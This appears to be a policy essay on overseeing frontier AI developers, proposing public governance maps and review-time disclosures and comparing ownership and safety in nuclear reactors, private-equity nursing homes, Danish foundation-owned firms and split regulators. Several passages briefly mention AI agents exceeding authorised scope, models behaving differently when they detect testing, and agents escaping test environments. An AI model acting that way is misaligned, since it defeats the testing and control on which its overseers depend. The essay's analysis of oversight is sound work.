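A proper answer would name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It would also describe a stop mechanism that somebody has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or admit that this has never happened. Each developer would add a "governance map" showing who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told.

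OpenAI could already supply much of this. It could name Zico Kolter as the chair of its safety committee, cite the October 2025 agreements, and report the two delays. Anthropic could name its trustees and directors, but it has no comparable public record of them changing a decision.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A committee that halts ten models a year may be vigilant, or the company's engineers may keep sending it unsafe models. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more revealing to count the decisions that change after a challenge, because that count includes problems that people fixed before anyone had to order a stop. At OpenAI, it could include the many releases that Kolter said his committee's questions had delayed in practice.

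For the third question, developers would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review agreed in advance. They would also commit to finishing certain checks before the next major step. If a model takes six months to build and nine to review, the developer may be training the next model before anyone has finished checking the last. Comparing the two times would not show that a model was safe, since a long review can still miss the main danger.

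Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing all this as a first step because a developer can do it alone, without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. Publication would not give anyone new power to stop a model, but they would later add outside supervisors whose power to halt certain actions would come first from contracts and then from law. As far as they could tell, no laboratory had yet described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

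They expect companies to try to manipulate the figures, for example by starting the clock late or defining the review narrowly. An independent supervisor could keep the records, but until one exists, each developer would count its own stops. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

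## What do other industries show about ownership and safety?

Five developers are too few to show how ownership affects safety, but other industries have many more companies and accidents to study. When companies with stronger profit incentives took over American nuclear reactors, safety did not get noticeably worse and may have improved. But more patients died after private equity funds bought American nursing homes. The most likely reason is that an unsafe reactor costs its owner money almost at once, while a nursing home can earn more by giving worse care.

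### Nuclear reactors with new owners

*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that for its first four decades the American nuclear industry consisted of regulated utilities, most of which owned only one or two reactors. State regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a fair return, so a utility could pass much of the cost of a shutdown on to its customers. In the late 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities then transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. These companies kept the gains from running a reactor well and bore the losses when it stopped.

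Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits. The economist Catherine Hausman tested this fear in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the transferred reactors, and from ten to eight at the others. A researcher using this method would attribute a fall of two to the transfer and the rest to a national trend.

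The method works only if both groups of reactors would have followed the same path had none changed hands. Hausman argues that state politics, rather than safety records, determined which reactors did. Between 1996 and 1998, before any transfers, the two groups had similar safety records. But the reactors that later changed hands had run at only 70% of capacity, compared with 82% for the others, so they may have had more room to improve.

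The study covers 103 reactors, with data up to 2009 for the measures in this table.

| Measure | Change after transfer | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

The last column matters because the new owners ran their reactors about 10% more, and a reactor that runs longer has more chances to go wrong. The falls in shutdowns and enforcement actions in that column are statistically significant at the 5% level, while none of the estimates in the middle column are. Those in the middle column make an increase of more than about 7% in unplanned shutdowns unlikely, but fires could have risen by as much as a quarter. Workers' exposure to radiation also seems to have fallen, though that estimate is imprecise too.

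Lost output gives owners a strong reason to avoid these events. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price at its own running cost, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs. A fire that stops it for a week therefore costs the owner more than $3 million before repairs, even if nobody is hurt or sues. Entergy, one of the new owners, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to fix a generator.

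Stopping a reactor for maintenance costs as much per day as a breakdown, so the profit motive could also lead an owner to postpone repairs. The profit motive favours safety when the same work prevents both breakdowns and accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can order an unsafe plant to close. This extends the incentive to other kinds of safety work, because any violation the NRC finds can reduce the owner's output.

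Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown. She warned that the incentive may fail for work that does not affect output, such as guarding the site or storing spent fuel, if the regulator does not enforce its rules. An owner who plans to close a plant soon has less reason to pay for repairs, because the plant has little future income to protect. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) pointed out that American reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable.

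The law also limits what an owner pays for a catastrophe. In 2010, each operator had to carry $375 million of private insurance, and after an accident the owners of all 104 reactors would have paid up to about $112 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $12 billion. The federal government was responsible for anything above that. The limit was the same for the new owners and the utilities, although the new owners stood to lose more from a week's shutdown.

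### Private equity in nursing homes

A private equity fund typically buys a company with a large amount of borrowed money, tries to increase its value, and sells it after three to seven years. The fund's managers usually keep 20% of the profit. They therefore have a stronger and more immediate financial incentive than most owners.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to patients when private equity funds bought nursing homes. The data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes a year between 2000 and 2017. Funds bought 1,674 homes over that period, in 128 deals. The study followed 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older Americans, who were staying briefly in a home, usually after leaving hospital. The main outcome was whether a patient died during the stay or in the following 90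 days.

Funds tended to buy larger homes in cities, with lower quality ratings, so in a simple comparison, existing problems could look like effects of the purchase. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared each home before and after its purchase, and with other for-profit homes in the same area and year. They also checked whether conditions were already getting worse before the purchase, and repeated the analysis with false, earlier purchase dates. Neither check suggested that the homes would have had the same results without the purchase. But the method cannot show how a purchase would have affected the homes that funds chose not to buy, and Gupta and colleagues accept that some of those might have benefited.

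Homes and patients also choose each other. After a purchase, homes admitted healthier people, which made their care look better than it was. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home with patients who lived relatively far from one, since people tend to pick a home near where they live. The two groups were very similar in age, sex and health, but 24% of those who lived closer went to a private equity home, compared with 4% of those who lived farther away.

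Suppose that 18.4% of the closer group died, compared with 18.0% of the other group. The share of patients who went to private equity homes was 20 percentage points higher in the closer group. If only those extra patients were affected, their risk of death must have risen by 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2 percentage points. The full analysis gives an increase of about this size, which is 11% of the average death rate. Without the correction for patients' health, the estimated increase was only 0.3 percentage points.

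Gupta and colleagues calculate that private equity ownership caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the number at 20,150, so revisions did not change the estimate much.

Staffing is one likely cause. After a purchase, the nursing staff who do most of the daily care worked about 3% fewer hours per patient. Registered nurses, who are more highly trained, worked about 10% more, but they provide only a small part of total hours. The funds may have avoided cutting registered nurses because the government checks their availability when it decides whether a home qualifies for Medicare payments. If so, this fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which predicts that effort moves towards whatever the payer measures.

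Debt may also have contributed to the fall in quality. Interest payments more than tripled after purchases, and the fall was concentrated in homes with larger debts and other liabilities. In 2007 the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought the chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and ManorCare had to rent them back. The chain went bankrupt in 2018, long after its investors had received a substantial return.

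Private equity has often improved product quality and workplace safety in other industries. Constantine Yannelis, a co-author of the study, told Quartz (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*) that these firms are often very good at optimising businesses, but that nursing homes have little incentive to improve care or even keep patients alive. The government provides about three-quarters of nursing homes' revenue at rates that do not depend on quality, and published quality ratings have little effect on where patients go.

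The harm seems not to have reached the patients least inclined to use a private equity home, who may even have done slightly better there. Gupta and colleagues also cite research with more favourable results. One study found that private equity increased staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Two others found that private equity homes did as well as or better than other homes during the Covid-19 pandemic.

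### Companies that foundations control

Reactor companies and nursing homes had profit-seeking owners before and after the changes, so neither study tests structural separation. Danish companies controlled by industrial foundations, such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, are closer to structural separation. These foundations have no owners and, as *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) explains, can give their profits away only to charity.

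*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. During that period, 1.5% of the foundation-owned companies closed or merged into another company, compared with 2.8% of the rest. The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, with equity funding 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% for the others. They lost fewer managers, after adjusting for how many they had, and scored slightly higher on a 0-to-1 index of long-term conduct (0.48 against 0.46).

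These differences are modest, and foundations may not have caused them. The foundation-owned companies were much larger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38, though most of the results also held among large companies alone. Founders may also be more likely to set up a foundation when their company is already strong. The foundation-owned companies did not have significantly fewer closures than family-owned ones.

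Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. This claim calls for some caution, partly because foundations have paid for much of the research. A *Corrigendum* (2019) by Thomsen and colleagues added that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped to fund the project. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant to Thomsen of about 1.05 million kroner. Independent researchers should check the results, although the funding does not make them wrong.

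Thomsen and colleagues used profitability to make their comparisons fairer but did not test whether foundations increase it. Earlier research by Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed about as well financially as others.

The 2018 study did not measure safety, but a long-term owner has more reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, a fund that plans to sell after five years faces about a 5% chance of losing its investment, while a foundation that plans to keep the company for 50 years faces about a 40% chance. Lower debt also gives an owner more reason to avoid disaster, because more of its own money is at stake.

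Most industrial foundations exist mainly to preserve a company, and a company can survive for a long time while harming outsiders. At a frontier developer, trustees with that purpose might resist a pause that threatened the business. Researchers could learn more about ownership and safety by comparing injuries, product recalls or pollution at foundation-owned companies with those at other companies.

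### Splitting promotion from regulation

Separation can also apply to the people who check a company. A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety, while it also developed nuclear weapons. According to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) describes early efforts to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold back the industry's growth.

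The commission first tried to separate promotion from regulation internally. In 1961 it gave regulation its own director, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to a different site. Critics still objected that one agency was regulating an industry it had helped to create. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that broke up the commission. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that the law gave promotion and weapons to one agency, now the Department of Energy, and most regulation to the NRC. Both agencies began work in January 1975.

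A historian writing on the agency's blog (NRC, 2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight". But the timing makes it hard to say how much the split achieved. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) finds that safety requirements began to multiply and licences began to take longer in about 1970, more than four years before the split. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992) points to other causes of tighter rules, including a 1969 environmental law and a 1971 court decision that applied it to reactors.

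Independence also did not guarantee competence. Rothwell writes that a series of accidents and rapid changes in the industry overwhelmed the NRC's staff. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, four years after the NRC opened. Nobody can know whether the old commission would have done better, because there was no similar agency to compare it with. The separation did last, though. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

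Company auditors had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. An auditor that challenges a client's accounts could lose the income from those other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design, to the listed companies they audit.

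Research from the time of the ban was divided on whether these services weakened audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies whose auditors earned more from other services were more likely to manage their reported earnings. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no sign that such auditors were less willing to warn that a client might fail. The Act also left a larger conflict of interest in place, because companies still pay their auditors. Under the White House accord, AI companies likewise hire their own auditors, so banning those auditors from selling them other services would remove only part of the conflict.

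### When does profit protect people?

Profit supports safety best when harm is visible, happens often enough for people to learn from it, and costs the owner a lot. These conditions help reconcile the reactor and nursing home results.

| Harm | Visible? | Frequent? | Costly to the owner? | Effect of stronger profit incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdowns and fires | Yes | Roughly one per reactor a year | Yes, through lost output | No clear harm, possibly safer |
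| Extra deaths in nursing homes | Not at any one home | Yes | Very little | More deaths |
| A reactor meltdown | Yes, once it happens | No | Yes, but not for all the damage | Not measured |

Frequent harm can still be hard to see. Suppose a nursing home has 300 short-stay patients a year, of whom 54 would normally die. An 11% increase under a new owner would mean six more deaths. The number could easily vary that much from year to year by chance, so neither the families nor an inspector could tell that the new owner was responsible. Gupta and colleagues could detect the effect only because they had records of millions of patients.

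Making harm visible also does little if the owner loses no money from it. If the government cut a nursing home's payments when more of its patients died than expected, the owner would have a reason to hire more nursing assistants. Gupta and colleagues suggest that better payment rules could lead private equity owners to behave differently. Changing the penalty might therefore improve safety as much as changing the owner, at least where someone can measure the harm.

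### Which industry does frontier AI resemble?

AI developers' everyday failures are more like reactor shutdowns. Customers notice when a service stops working or an agent deletes their files, and they can switch to a competitor. Some safety work also improves the product. A business is more likely to buy an agent that stays within its authorised scope, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A profit-seeking owner may handle problems like these reasonably well.

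Other dangers are closer to the nursing home case. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer tested a model thoroughly, and most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not the developer's customers. A developer could cut the time it spends checking whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested, and no customer would see a worse product. The damage might appear only after the company released several more models. By then, many of the staff and investors who gained from the early release could have sold their shares, much as ManorCare's investors took out money years before the chain failed.

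AI catastrophe also differs from both cases because it has never happened. Nuclear engineers know many of the smaller failures that can lead to a damaged reactor core, which is why Hausman could use unplanned shutdowns as a sign of risk. Nobody has established which AI incidents are signs of a coming catastrophe. Agents escaping from test environments are an obvious candidate, but a developer could prevent every escape and still miss a different danger. Without accident statistics, insurers and investors also have little basis for charging a careless developer more.

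A catastrophe could destroy the developer, which gives its owners a reason for caution. It could also kill them, a risk that investors in nursing homes don't face from their investment. But these risks affect the owners' decisions only if they believe the danger is real, and disinterested trustees would have the same personal reason to be careful. The owners could also reason, as in the competition objection, that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway.

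According to Hausman, nuclear operators realised after Three Mile Island that an accident at one plant could lead to the closure of all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors and spreads good practice. AI developers may have similar reasons to police each other, since a disaster at one could lead governments to shut down the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning their own standards body within weeks of the reports on the Hugging Face attack. But reactor operators already had a regulator that could close their plants, which American AI developers still lacked in early December 2026.

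AI has no such regulator, so it is risky to apply the encouraging reactor results to it. The new reactor owners were more exposed to the market, but they still needed a federal licence and had to admit government inspectors. The study therefore shows the effect of stronger profit incentives only under strict supervision, while frontier developers today are closer to having no such supervision.
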